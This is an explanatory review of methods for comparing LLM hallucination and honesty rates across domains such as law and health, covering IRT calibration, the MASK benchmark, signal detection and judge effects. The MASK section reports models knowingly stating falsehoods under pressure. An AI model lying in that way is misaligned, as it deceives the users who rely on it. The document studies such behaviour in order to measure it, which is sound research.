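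With few models, an item may happen to separate the strong ones from the weak ones perfectly. The best-fitting curve is then a vertical step, and the item's estimated discrimination grows without limit. In Sharma and colleagues' study of 29 models, between 14% and 26% of the items had discriminations above 5, so the researchers capped them at that value. The estimated difficulties also shifted when they restarted the calculation from different random values, although the order of the hardest and easiest domains stayed the same.

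Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured how misleading such estimates can be. They split their models into two halves, chose the 25 HarmBench items with the highest discrimination in one half, and re-estimated those items' discrimination in the other. The items kept only 38% of their discrimination. Adding a statistical assumption that extreme values are unlikely raised this to 76%. Small samples can therefore work for some purposes, but a researcher using default software settings could easily pick the wrong items.

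Comparing the size of a model's lead in law with the size of its lead in health requires comparing the scales of the two sets of questions, which is also hard to do with few models. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared the scales of MMLU and its successor MMLU-Pro using six models with results on both. On the logit scale, a one-unit difference on MMLU corresponded to 0.98 units on MMLU-Pro. Although this is close to one-to-one, the comparison had a good chance of detecting only differences of about 25% or more. Detecting a 10% difference would take roughly 23 models.

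Larger samples partly solve the problem, as the close agreement between Paquin and Jain's two random halves showed. But both halves contained close relatives of the same original models, so their agreement doesn't show that the same questions would be hard for different models. When Paquin and Jain compared 99 older models with 606 newer ones, the correlation in question difficulty fell to 0.832, whereas noise alone would have lowered it only to 0.967. So a question's difficulty depends partly on which generation of models answers it.

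Zheng and Yang dealt with related models more directly. They allowed each owner no more than five models per family and kept all of an owner's models in the same half of the data. In further runs, they removed models whose names indicated that they were merged or adapted from others, and left out each family in turn. The same four benchmarks showed excess swapping every time. A few prolific uploaders are therefore unlikely to have produced the result, though models from different owners can still be adapted from the same original model.

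Other researchers avoid the assumptions of IRT where possible. Sharma and colleagues found that 29 models were too few for confirmatory factor analysis, the standard test of invariance, so they used simpler statistics and compared each with simulated data. Stewart and colleagues chose the Mantel–Haenszel procedure over a full IRT comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic models. Simulated data can show what chance would produce under the researchers' assumptions, but can't correct for wrong assumptions, such as treating 21 models from one company as independent test-takers.

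A different objection would apply even with unlimited models. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that IRT treats errors as random once ability is known, whereas language models make systematic ones. They write a model's score on item i as

φ_i = θ_i + s(x_i) + r(h) + g(c) + ε_i,

where θ_i is the model's underlying score on the item and ε_i is random noise. The other terms are the effects of the item's wording x_i, of settings h such as temperature, and of the surrounding context c. A benchmark usually has one wording per question, so the effect of that wording doesn't average out and becomes part of the item's apparent difficulty.

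Jo and Wilson add that IRT can change what a score means. Under the two-parameter formula, a model's estimated ability depends on the total discrimination of the items it got right, not just their number. Suppose two models each answer 10 of the same 20 questions correctly. If the first model's correct answers are all on questions with a discrimination of 2, and the second's are all on questions with a discrimination of 0.5, their totals are 20 and 5. The first model then gets a much higher ability estimate, although their accuracy is the same.

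A plain average also assumes that errors are random, and it treats every question as equally informative, so returning to averages would not solve the problem. Jo and Wilson hold that no single theory of ability is best and that researchers should state which one they use. Asking each question in several wordings would help with either kind of score, if the wordings resemble the ones people use.

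## Tests of what a model knows against what it says

Asking a question in several wordings is also the usual way to find out what a model believes, which researchers must do before they can measure its honesty. They can't look up a belief as they can a fact, so they have to infer it from the model's other answers or its internal activity. If this works better in one domain than in another, the honesty scores can differ even though the model is equally honest in both.

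### Asking neutrally, then under pressure

In the MASK benchmark, Ren and colleagues count a model's answer as its belief if the model gives that answer consistently when nothing in the prompt gives it a reason to deceive. Most of the 1,500 examples concern a fact that the model should have learned in training, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The researchers ask about the fact neutrally three times, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. Separately, they give the model a task in which a false statement would be useful, such as drafting a press statement. A judging model records which answer each response commits to, and a program compares the recorded answers.

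Ren and colleagues count an answer under pressure as a lie if the model's neutral answers agree with each other and the answer under pressure contradicts them. If the model avoids the point under pressure, or its neutral answers conflict, they record the case separately. Among ten leading models of early 2025, lie rates ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2.

The benchmark's honesty score is 100% minus the lie rate, so a model with few stable beliefs scores well. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, had the lowest lie rate of the models tested (13.1%), but it was explicitly honest in only 13.9% of cases. In the other 73%, it either evaded the point or had no stable belief.

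The same thing can happen between domains. Suppose a model has stable beliefs about 90% of the health facts in a test and 50% of the law facts, and under pressure it lies about 40% of those facts in each domain. Its lie rate over all the facts is then 36% in health and 20% in law, so it looks more honest about law only because it has stable beliefs about fewer of the law facts.

Leaving out the facts on which the model has no belief gives a rate of 40% in both domains. When Ren and colleagues made this correction in comparing models of different sizes, the tendency of larger models to lie more often weakened but didn't disappear. However, the remaining facts may not be comparable across domains. In the invented example, they would be nearly all of the health facts but only the better-known half of the law facts.

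Ren and colleagues break their results down by type of pressure, not by subject, so they can't show whether models lie more readily about health than about law. A comparison of subjects would also need equally strong pressure in each. For example, a request to hide a drug's side effects may make a model more cautious than a request to misstate a filing deadline. One of the six types of example avoids the problem of measuring beliefs, because the prompt gives the model the facts and then encourages it to tell the user something else.

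The measurement is fairly accurate but too imprecise to detect small gaps. When the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, their labels matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time. They also asked GPT-4o, outside its assigned role, whether it had just lied, and its replies matched the benchmark's labels 83.6% of the time.

Confessions are weak evidence, however. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked models about traits that nobody had trained them to have. Llama-3.3-70B admitted to inventing citations on 8 of 40 questions, while each of two Qwen models did so on only one. (Since ordinary models do sometimes invent citations, some of these "false" confessions may have been true.)

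Some newer benchmarks use "honesty" to mean something else. *CLINIC* (2025), which covers healthcare, measures how often a model chooses an answer such as "unsure" instead of a wrong one. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) combines three scores for restraint and for how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Neither tests whether a model's statements match its beliefs. A model that sincerely states wrong answers would do badly on *CLINIC* but could still do well on MASK, so comparing the two scores can't show whether a model is more or less honest about health than about other subjects.

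### Beliefs that change with the context

MASK relies on the assumption that pressure changes what a model says but not what it believes. To protect this assumption, Ren and colleagues left out prompts that present supposed new evidence. But weaker cues can also change a model's judgment.

In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) asked 21 open models whether statements about cities, medical treatments and word meanings were true, false or neither. They then asked again after showing the models 100 statements about invented things, such as a city called Norminsk. A model often rejected more than half of the true statements it had accepted the first time. Statements about well-known fictional places, such as Bikini Bottom, generally had less effect.

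The statements that models stopped accepting often contained technical terms, obscure concepts or ambiguities. Law and medicine are full of technical terms, so a model's beliefs there may be harder to establish than its beliefs about cities. However, the models' beliefs may not have changed, because reading a hundred strange statements might make a model more likely to choose "neither" for any statement.

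### Wrong answers to questions a model can answer

A model can answer a question wrong because it lacks the knowledge or because it fails to use knowledge it has. Kim and colleagues designed their rephrasing test to separate these two causes. They tested two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on general trivia questions. When a model got a question wrong, they tried 30 paraphrases along with different instructions and sampling settings.

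If any version produced the right answer, they called the error a "semantic illusion", meaning the model had access to the knowledge. If every version produced a confident wrong answer, they called it a "confabulation". About ten paraphrases gave nearly the same labels as all 30 (Cohen's kappa of about 0.8). The table shows the shares of wrong answers with ten paraphrases.

| Instructions used | Knowledge accessible | Knowledge not accessible | Model expressed uncertainty |
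|---|---|---|---|
| Only "answer the question" | 62% | 36% | 2% |
| Also one inviting "I don't know" | 64% | 4% | 32% |

Most errors were therefore on questions that the models could sometimes answer. The share of errors made without accessible knowledge depended almost entirely on whether the instructions explicitly allowed the model to abstain. A benchmark that explicitly allowed abstention in law but not in health would show far more confabulation in health, even if the model knew equally little about both.

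An answer counts as "accessible" if the model gets even one version of the question right, which is a generous standard. For a typical question of this kind, Gemma answered 17% of the paraphrases correctly and Llama 13%. Some of these successes may have been lucky guesses. A model with a 5% chance of guessing the answer has a 40% chance of being right at least once in ten independent attempts, but it has practically no chance of guessing a DOI. The model would therefore appear to have more knowledge that it fails to use in domains where answers are easier to guess.

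Kim and colleagues checked that their paraphrases gave no hints, but this doesn't rule out luck. Better evidence that the distinction between errors with and without accessible knowledge is meaningful is that it predicts which errors are easy to fix. Without the invitation to abstain, a group of seven existing uncertainty-based methods corrected about 30% of the flagged errors with accessible knowledge and 4% of those without it.

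Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, used a much stricter test of knowledge. They asked each question six times and counted the model as knowing the answer only if it was right every time. They then asked the questions the model knew again with other prompts, including realistic requests and instructions to be truthful. The models got between 3% and 14% of them wrong. For example, Llama-3.1-8B first correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when told to be truthful.

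To check their labels, Simhi and colleagues used steering, adding a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity to push it towards correct answers. Steering adds no facts, so it should help mostly when the model already knows the answer. On one set of trivia questions, it corrected 13% to 21% of errors on known answers and 5% to 7% of errors on unknown ones.

Their results for Llama on two sets of questions show how researchers could use this method to compare domains. Both sets cover general knowledge, but one is much harder for the model.

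| Llama-3.1-8B | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right in all six attempts | 66.0% | 30.8% |
| Wrong in all six attempts | 30.6% | 64.4% |
| Known answers that it got wrong with a realistic prompt | 5.2% | 10.6% |
| The same errors as a share of all questions | 3.4% | 3.3% |

An ordinary benchmark would show a gap of more than 30 points between these sets, nearly all of it due to missing knowledge. Errors on known answers make up about the same share of all questions in both sets. But when Llama knew the answer, it was twice as likely to get it wrong in Natural Questions, and this rate is the one that describes its behaviour. Llama may still know the answers less reliably in the harder set, since six correct attempts can't distinguish a fact it always gets right from one it gets right 90% of the time.

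The method also doesn't suit every domain. Simhi and colleagues removed questions with long answers, allowed the model at most five tokens (words or parts of words) and required an exact match. These restrictions work for the name of an animal but would exclude many legal and medical answers.

The two studies can also label the same question differently. A model that answers correctly in one wording out of ten has accessible knowledge by Kim and colleagues' definition, but wouldn't meet Simhi and colleagues' standard. Simhi and colleagues call errors on known answers "dishonest" because they conflict with what the model knows, but such errors aren't necessarily lies. Ren and colleagues' definition of a lie also requires intent, and a realistic question about Greenland gives the model no motive to deceive.

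### Scoring real and invented items together

A test that uses invented items doesn't have to establish what a model believes. But it also needs real items, because a model can reject every fake by rejecting everything, as the Gemma models did with medicines.

Jung and Gonen (2026) found a milder version of this in *PhantomBench*. They made 62,411 names and terms by recombining parts of real ones, and kept only those that never appeared in 3.4 billion documents. On the full set, Llama 3.1 8B gave information about invented items in 7.3% of its responses, compared with 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. However, the models that declined to answer most often on invented items also tended to decline more often on real ones.

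Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell real from fake from the willingness to claim knowledge. In this theory, each name gives the model some amount of evidence that it is real, and the model claims to know it if the evidence exceeds a threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* gives the standard formulas, in which H is the share of real items that the model claims to know and F is the share of invented ones:

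d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½(z(H) + z(F)).

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Sensitivity, d′, is how far apart the real and invented items are for the model. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. A positive c is conservative (*Sensitivity or Criterion?*, 2026), while a negative c means the model leans towards claiming knowledge.

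| | Real items claimed | Invented items claimed | Sensitivity d′ | Criterion c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain A | 80% | 20% | 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68 | 0 |
| Domain B | 93% | 42% | 1.48 − (−0.20) = 1.68 | −0.64 |

A test with only invented items would show twice as much fabrication in domain B, while a test with only real items would suggest that the model knew more in B. Testing with both kinds of item shows that the model distinguishes real items from invented ones equally well in both domains, but claims knowledge more readily in B.

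Psychologists use the same approach in overclaiming questionnaires, which ask people how familiar they are with a list of names and terms, some of them invented. PISA 2012, an international survey of 15-year-olds, included three invented mathematics terms: "proper number", "subjunctive scaling" and "declarative fraction". John Jerrim, Phil Parker and Nikki Shure used the answers to compare overclaiming across nine English-speaking countries, which raises the question of whether the terms worked the same way in each country.

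Three items allow only a limited test of invariance. A model with one trait can reproduce almost any set of correlations between three items, so the test of the lowest level of invariance can hardly fail. Tests of the higher levels, which matter for comparing averages, can fail. For example, the fake term "proper number" resembles the real term "proper fraction". If schools in one country used "proper fraction" more, their students might claim to know "proper number" more often without being more boastful.

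The same problem affects domains, and signal detection doesn't remove it. Suppose the model uses the same threshold in domains A and B, but every name in B, real or invented, seems 0.64 units more familiar. The share of real items it claims to know then rises from 80% in A to 93% in B, and the share of invented ones from 20% to 42%, as in the table. A lower threshold and more familiar-sounding names produce identical results, just as more knowledge and easier questions do in item response theory.

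Suppose instead that only the invented names become more convincing, so the model claims to know 80% of real items and 42% of invented ones. Then d′ falls to 1.04 and c to −0.32, even though the model and its threshold haven't changed. Comparisons between models are again safer. If one model's criterion drops much more than another's between health and law, the names alone are unlikely to explain the difference.

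The terms in *PhantomBench* show how hard it is to make invented items equivalent across domains. One invented medical term is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a real drug, so a model could reasonably infer that the term means a skin inflammation caused by it, yet this response would count as a hallucination. The legal term "affirmoxy" offers no such clue. Human raters found the invented terms about as plausible and specific as rare real ones, but this check covered terms overall and did not test whether law and medicine matched. Medicine also supplied 82% of the invented terms and law only 2%, so the overall hallucination rate for terms is weak evidence about law.

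The wording of the prompt also affects the criterion. Jung and Gonen's six main models hallucinated on 33.4% of prompts that asked what an invented item meant, but on 16.2% of those that asked whether it existed. *Represented but misread* (2026) studied a different task, judging whether a text was written by AI, and varied the share of AI texts stated in the prompt. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% shifted the criterion by an average of 1.19, nearly twice the difference between domains A and B, while sensitivity stayed roughly the same. The criterion therefore depends on both the model and the prompt, so a comparison of domains has to use the same prompt in each.

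### Signals inside the model

Another approach is to look inside a model for activity that predicts wrong answers. If the same activity predicted errors in every domain, that would be some evidence for a single tendency to hallucinate, and researchers could use the activity to predict errors without a separate verifier for each field.

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested whether neurons that predict a model's errors in one knowledge domain also predict them in others. Earlier research had found that fewer than 0.1% of the neurons in certain layers were enough to predict errors on general trivia. Using five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, Vaddi and Vaddi trained a detector based on such neurons in each of six domains and tested each one in all six. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong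 answer a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

| Domain tested | Task | Detector trained in the same domain | Average of detectors from other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | answer trivia questions | 0.861 | 0.536 |
| Law | identify the holding of a case | 0.796 | 0.597 |
| Finance | classify the sentiment of financial news | 0.811 | 0.568 |
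| Science | answer school science questions | 0.802 | 0.590 |
| Morality | judge whether an action is wrong | 0.846 | 0.574 |
| Code | detect security flaws | 0.585 | 0.515 |

The average fell from 0.783 within a domain to 0.563 across domains. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that hallucination involves different groups of neurons in different domains. But as the second column shows, each domain also had its own dataset and task. Some of the errors, such as labeling a neutral sentence about a company as positive, are misclassifications that most benchmarks wouldn't count as hallucinations.

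The task could also explain the exceptions. Detectors transferred best between law and science, with scores of 0.698 and 0.722. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that both fields require structured reasoning, but both datasets are also multiple-choice.

Some detectors did much worse than chance in a new domain. In Nemotron-4B, the detector trained on code scored 0.210 on moral questions, so it usually gave right answers higher error scores than wrong ones. Vaddi and Vaddi think the same neurons may signal errors in one domain and correct answers in the other. A simpler possibility is that the detector learned which answer the model was about to give. Both tasks have two possible answers, and if most errors were "yes" in one and "no" in the other, such a detector would do worse than chance in the new domain. The detector had also barely worked on code, where it scored 0.563.

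If a detector selects different neurons in different domains, that is weak evidence of separate mechanisms, because the selection also changes considerably within a domain. When a detector was retrained on the same domain with a different random seed, the old and new sets shared an average of 47% of the neurons that appeared in either. Asking the model to reason step by step also changed the selection, reducing the number of neurons for general knowledge in Nemotron-4B from 131 to 55.

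Switching the neurons off changed the hallucination rate by only 0.19 percentage points, which was not significant. The neurons may therefore predict errors without causing them.

### One scale or several

A detector can also fail because its baseline reading differs between domains. Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025) showed this in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, using much more uniform tasks. They gave Llama 3.1 8B questions about multiplication, the years of historical events and the number of times a word appeared in a list. Every answer was a number in the same sentence template. They made some answers wrong by changing the number, then measured the model's internal activity as it read each answer.

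The "hidden score" measures how spread out the model's internal representations are, and the "attention score" measures how much each token attends to itself. The table shows the AUROC of each for the largest errors.

| | Mathematics | History | Counting | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden score | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Attention score | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The attention score did worse on the combined set than in any single domain. To see how this can happen, suppose right answers score 1 in mathematics and 5 in history, and wrong answers score 2 and 6. Within each domain, wrong answers score higher than right ones. In the combined set, however, a wrong answer in mathematics scores below a right one in history, so the AUROC falls from 1 to 0.75. This is the same problem as unequal intercepts in a survey.

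Yeats and colleagues fixed the scale problem by giving each answer its own baseline. They replaced the number in the answer with each of six nearby numbers, such as one more or two less, and measured how far the original score was from the variants' average score. For the smallest errors in the combined set, the hidden score's AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.96, and the attention score's rose from 0.55 to 0.89. Most of the apparent failure across domains therefore came from the scale of the scores, not the absence of a signal.

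This correction is easy for numbers but harder for a court's reasoning, which has no obvious set of slightly wrong alternatives. The model also read errors that the researchers had inserted, and it may process its own errors differently. Different baselines can't explain the results of Vaddi and Vaddi, who scored each target domain separately, because adding the same amount to every score in a domain doesn't change their order or the AUROC.

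### Five errors in two hundred answers

How often a model makes errors in a domain also affects how well a detector appears to work there. On commonsense questions, *HalluScan* reports an AUROC of 0.932 (95% interval 0.883 to 0.976) for a method that compares several answers to the same question. Only 5 of the 200 answers were wrong, so each error accounts for a fifth of the result. If the method had rated one of them the least likely to be wrong, the AUROC could have dropped to about 0.75. The interval comes from resampling the same five errors, so it can't account for other kinds of error.

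*HalluScan* also tested whether a cut-off chosen in one domain worked in another, using the F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of flagged answers that are wrong. Cut-offs from the science questions scored 0.85 on science, 0.82 on open-domain questions and 0.06 on commonsense. A program that flagged every answer would have scored 0.96, 0.85 and 0.05, so the low commonsense score does not by itself show that the cut-offs failed to transfer. The paper attributes the pattern to the domains' different error rates, which were 93%, 74% and 2.5%.

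A detector may fail in a new domain because the domains involve different mechanisms or because it fits its own dataset too closely. To tell which, researchers need to change one thing at a time. Simhi and colleagues kept the questions the same and changed the style of prompt, and their detectors lost less than five percentage points. A similar test for domains would use the same task and answer format for law and health, with at least two independent sets of questions in each. If a detector trained on one set of law questions failed on the other, the dataset would be the likely cause. If it worked on both law sets but failed on health, that would be much better evidence that the model goes wrong in different ways in the two fields.

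## How to design a benchmark whose domains can be compared

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 short-answer questions about law and 1,000 about health, all in the same format. A judging model flags 34% of one model's law responses and 20% of its health responses as fabrications. To find out what the 14-point gap means, the designer has to rule out possible explanations one at a time, and much of this work has to happen before anyone runs the benchmark.

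### State the claim

People use gaps like this one to support three different claims, each of which needs its own measure.

| Claim | Measure | Do the domains need a common scale? |
|---|---|---|
| Level: the model gives more false answers in law | false answers as a share of all questions | yes |
| Ranking: model A beats model B in health but not in law | difference between the models within each domain | no |
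| Guessing: when it lacks the answer, the model guesses more often in law | false answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | yes |

Choosing the claim and its measure in advance prevents researchers from trying several denominators and publishing the one with the widest gap.

The claim should also specify which questions it covers. *New Report* (2026), from NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. A claim about "law" normally covers the larger population, so its margin of error has to allow for the choice of questions.

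In the invented benchmark, the claim is about level: on equally demanding questions, the model gives more false answers in law than in health.

### Link the domains

The responses alone can't show whether a model is worse at law or the law questions are harder, so the designer needs some other reason to treat certain questions as equally hard. There are four main options.

| Link | What the domains share | What the designer has to assume |
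|---|---|---|
| Shared templates | the wording, such as "In what year did X appear?" | the answers are equally easy to recall and to guess |
| Invented items | the right response, which is not to claim knowledge | the invented names are equally convincing |
| Matching on obscurity | how much people have written about the subject | equally obscure facts are equally hard |
| Difficulty rubric | a written description of each level of difficulty | a level means the same in both fields |

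Only the rubric covers both the facts and the reasoning in professional questions. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) provides 18 scales for rating what a question demands. Each runs from 0 to "5 or more" and has three example questions per level. One scale measures knowledge of the applied sciences, which include medicine and law, so a question about a drug dose and one about a filing deadline can be rated on the same scale. Another measures how unlikely a question is to have already appeared in textbooks, in tests or online.

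GPT-4o used the scales to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. The ratings depend on the text of each question rather than on how models answered it, so a domain doesn't count as harder just because every model does badly in it. The ratings agreed closely with the consensus of five people, with an average agreement of 0.86, where 1 is perfect.

This agreement shows that people and GPT-4o read the scales in the same way. It doesn't show that a level-4 law question is as hard for a model as a level-4 medical question, because all the raters could underestimate how hard law questions are. When NIST estimated the difficulty of GPQA-Diamond questions from the answers of 22 models, it found only a weak relationship with the difficulty labels that the question writers assigned.

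The features that make a question hard also vary by task. Cui, Debelak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Something Hard(er)?*, had a language model propose explanations for why some questions were harder than others, then tested those explanations on new questions. School mathematics problems were harder when later steps depended on earlier results. Pronoun puzzles were harder when they required an unstated step or knowledge of how objects behave. A rubric that left out one of these features would misjudge the difficulty of questions in one of the tasks. When Cui and colleagues edited questions to add or remove such features, difficulty changed in the predicted direction, so designers who lack easy law questions, for example, could create them by editing existing ones.

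Each link has a different weakness, so a designer should use at least two. If a similar gap between domains remains whether the designer uses rubric ratings or matches on obscurity, a flaw in either method is less likely to explain it.

In the invented benchmark, the rubric rates 60% of the law questions as hard, but only 40% of the health questions. Comparing questions at the same difficulty level rules out this difference as the explanation for a gap in scores between the two fields, provided that each level means the same thing in both.

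### Why a question has no twin in another domain

Researchers who compare languages have a more direct link, because they can ask the same question twice. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, tested about 80 models on multiple-choice questions in English and 13 other languages. If θ_mk is the ability of model m in language k, and question i has the same difficulty b_i in every language, the difference in the log-odds of a right answer between languages k and k′ is

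(θ_mk − b_i) − (θ_mk′ − b_i) = θ_mk − θ_mk′.

Measuring the gap between languages within each set of questions cancels out the set's difficulty, so the sets don't have to be equally hard. On questions that required no local knowledge, models did better in English, by an average of 0.79 logits. On questions about local culture, the results were mixed. Subtracting the first gap from the second left an advantage for the local language in 98% of the combinations of model and language.

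The method assumes that translation doesn't change a question's difficulty, but it often does. Dhar and colleagues found that the translated MMLU questions they tested differed in difficulty from the English versions by an average of 1.5 logits, even after allowing for overall differences between languages.

Translating a question keeps the fact it asks about, but moving it from law to health changes that fact. For example, "How long does a client have to sue for negligence?" has no medical version with the same answer, so comparing scores across the two domains does not cancel out differences between the facts.

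Within a domain, a designer can still ask the same questions under two conditions. For example, they can ask the same law questions with and without web search, do the same for health, and compare how much the results change in each domain. The difficulty of the questions then largely cancels, as it does when the same questions are compared between languages. This comparison can show that search helps less in law than in health, but not that models fabricate more in law.

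### Use the same judges in every domain

If one judge grades the law answers and another grades the health answers, nobody can tell whether a difference in scores comes from the judges' strictness or from the domains. Every judge should therefore grade answers from every domain, an arrangement statisticians call a crossed design.

Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, shows how much crossing matters for AI coding agents. These agents consist of a language model and a "scaffold", the program that gives the model its tools and prompts. On a public leaderboard, 93 of 111 models appeared in only one scaffold. In an analysis of all 166 runs, scaffolds accounted for 38% of the variation in ability. In the 35 runs where models and scaffolds were properly crossed, they accounted for 14%, although with so few runs the share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 39%.

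Judges can differ widely in strictness. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), 12 judging models graded the same essays from a Brazilian exam, and the strictest and most lenient were 219 points apart on a scale from 0 to 1,000.

Adding questions doesn't remove this kind of error. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, calculated how reliably a benchmark with one judge separates AI systems as the number of questions grows. The reliability approaches a limit of

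σ_s² / (σ_s² + σ_sj²),

where σ_s² is the variance between systems and σ_sj² is the variance that arises because judges favour different systems. The number of questions doesn't appear in the formula. On MT-Bench, a set of conversational tasks, the limit was 0.798 for current judges, just short of the conventional target of 0.8, and reaching the target took five judges. These judges gave scores from 0 to 5. When they instead chose the better of two responses, the limit rose to 0.986, so the number of judges needed depends heavily on the grading method.

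The judges should also come from different developers, since Anand found that judges from different model families disagreed about twice as much as judges from the same family. Repeated gradings should be checked to make sure each one is a new verdict. In Anand's study, the service that ran the judges initially returned a stored copy of the earlier verdict in 99.8% of repeats, which made the judges look perfectly consistent.

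All the judges may still be stricter about law, so specialists need to grade a sample from each domain without seeing the judges' verdicts. In the invented benchmark, specialists grade 400 responses per domain and find that the judge catches 90% of fabrications in both domains, but wrongly flags 10% of the other responses in law and 2.5% in health. This difference is the judge-by-domain effect. Correcting for these error rates lowers the law rate from 34% to 30% and leaves the health rate at 20%, so the judge's mistakes account for 4 points of the gap.

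### Fit one model to all the verdicts

The designer can estimate these effects together. If several judges grade several models' responses, the log-odds that judge j flags model m's response to question i in domain d are

μ + δ_d + γr_i + θ_m + τ_md + v_i + e_mi + s_j + κ_jd + ω_mj.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| μ | the overall level |
| δ_d | the effect of the domain, shared by all models |
| γr_i | the effect of the question's rubric level, r_i |
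| θ_m | the model's general tendency to fabricate |
| τ_md | the model's particular weakness or strength in the domain |
| v_i | anything else about the question that affects all models |
| e_mi | anything particular to this model's response to this question |
| s_j | the judge's general strictness |
| κ_jd | the judge's extra strictness in the domain |
| ω_mj | the judge's bias for or against the model |

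The formula extends the many-facet Rasch model, which has terms for item difficulty and rater severity. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies the Rasch model to language models. The formula includes the term e_mi because several judges grade the same response. Without it, three verdicts on one answer would count as verdicts on three separate answers.

For a claim about models in general, the adjusted gap is the difference in δ between law and health. For a claim about a single model, the designer adds the difference in that model's τ. A change in ranking depends only on τ, because δ is the same for every model.

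The meaning of δ depends on two choices. The rubric term is the link between the domains, so if the rubric underestimates the difficulty of law questions, δ will include that error. The specialists also have to be in the data as a reference judge, with s, κ and ω set to zero. Otherwise, if every judge were stricter about law, δ would include that strictness too.

The formula also assumes that a step up the rubric has the same effect in both domains. If harder questions raise the fabrication rate more in law than in health, the gap between the domains changes with the level, and the designer should report a gap for each level.

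*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) recommends treating the judges as fixed if the conclusion is only about those judges, and as random if it should also hold for other competent judges. Treating them as random usually makes the intervals wider.

Standard software can fit such models. Bulut fitted a smaller one to 83,000 results in a few minutes, and tested whether a term was needed by removing it and checking how much the fit worsened. The formula treats a judge's strictness as a constant shift in log-odds, which only approximates the effect of missed fabrications and false alarms. The designer should therefore check that the results roughly match the direct correction from the specialists' grades.

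### Decide what to do with flagged questions

The designer should also test individual questions for differential item functioning (DIF) between model families. This can show whether a family's apparent weakness in law comes from a few odd questions, but it can't explain a gap that all families share.

Deleting every question flagged for DIF can remove part of the subject being tested. In *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, Maeda and Lu (2025) examined 42,180 English and mathematics questions from American school tests. They trained language models to predict DIF from the text of a question, then identified the words that influenced the predictions. Many of these words marked small sub-topics that the tests were supposed to cover. The predictions explained only 4% to 32% of the variation in DIF, depending on the groups compared.

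If DIF tests flag 60 of the 1,000 law questions in the invented benchmark, and specialists find that 10 of the 60 have wrong reference answers, the designer should correct those 10 before calculating any rates. Even rare errors of this kind can matter. In a set of school mathematics problems, Cui and colleagues found that the 1% with faulty reference answers were 3.7 logits harder than the rest.

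If most of the other 50 questions are about tax law, one model family may know less tax law, so the designer should keep those questions and report tax law separately. When nobody can explain why a question was flagged, keeping it and publishing the gap both with and without such questions is better than quietly deleting it.

### Publish the responses and the adjusted gaps

We can now split up the raw gap in the invented benchmark. After correction for the judge's errors, the model's fabrication rates in law are 12% on easy questions and 42% on hard ones. In health, they are 8% on easy questions and 38% on hard ones. If half the questions in each domain are hard, the overall rates are 27% in law and 23% in health.

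| | Law | Health | Gap in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 34% | 20% | 14 | 10 to 18 |
| Corrected for the judge's errors | 30% | 20% | 10 | 4 to 16 |
| Also adjusted to the same question mix | 27% | 23% | 4 | −2 to 10 |

Of the 14 points, 4 come from the judge, 6 from the mix of questions and 4 from something else. Adjusting for the mix first would attribute about 5 points each to the judge and the mix, and leave the same 4. The interval for those 4 points includes zero, so the benchmark hasn't shown that the model fabricates more in law on equally demanding questions, or that the domains are equal.

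The remaining 4 points could reflect how much the model knows rather than how willing it is to guess. Suppose that, with the same question mix, the model fails to answer 45% of the law questions and 38% of the health questions correctly. It then guesses wrongly on about 60% of those questions in both domains (27/45 and 23/38).

Other researchers can check such a breakdown only if they have the individual responses. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* describes OpenEval, a common format already used for 10.7 million responses from 444 models. It stores the original question and the version the model received separately, along with the model's settings, response and score. To compare domains, researchers would also need each question's rubric level and the verdict of every judge and specialist.

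The main objection to publishing the questions is that developers may train models on them, deliberately or by accident. If this happened more in one domain, it would create a new gap between domains. Designers can reduce the risk by releasing scores and ratings for every question but the text of only some, but outsiders then can't check whether the ratings of the hidden questions are reasonable.

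### How many questions and models

These rough estimates assume a judge as accurate as the one in the example and an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists.

| Aim | What it takes |
|---|---|
| Detect an adjusted gap of 10 points in one model | 800 questions and 330 specialist grades per domain |
| Detect an adjusted gap of 4 points in one model | 5,000 questions and 2,000 specialist grades per domain |
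| Detect a 10% difference between the units of two domains' scales | 23 to 31 models |
| Test single questions for DIF | hundreds of models per family |

The figure of 23 to 31 models comes from Costa, who recommends choosing models from different families and across the whole range of scores. The DIF figure is based on Maeda and Lu, who say such tests need at least hundreds of people in each group. Few model families have that many independent members, so most benchmarks can only test for large effects or test whole sub-topics.

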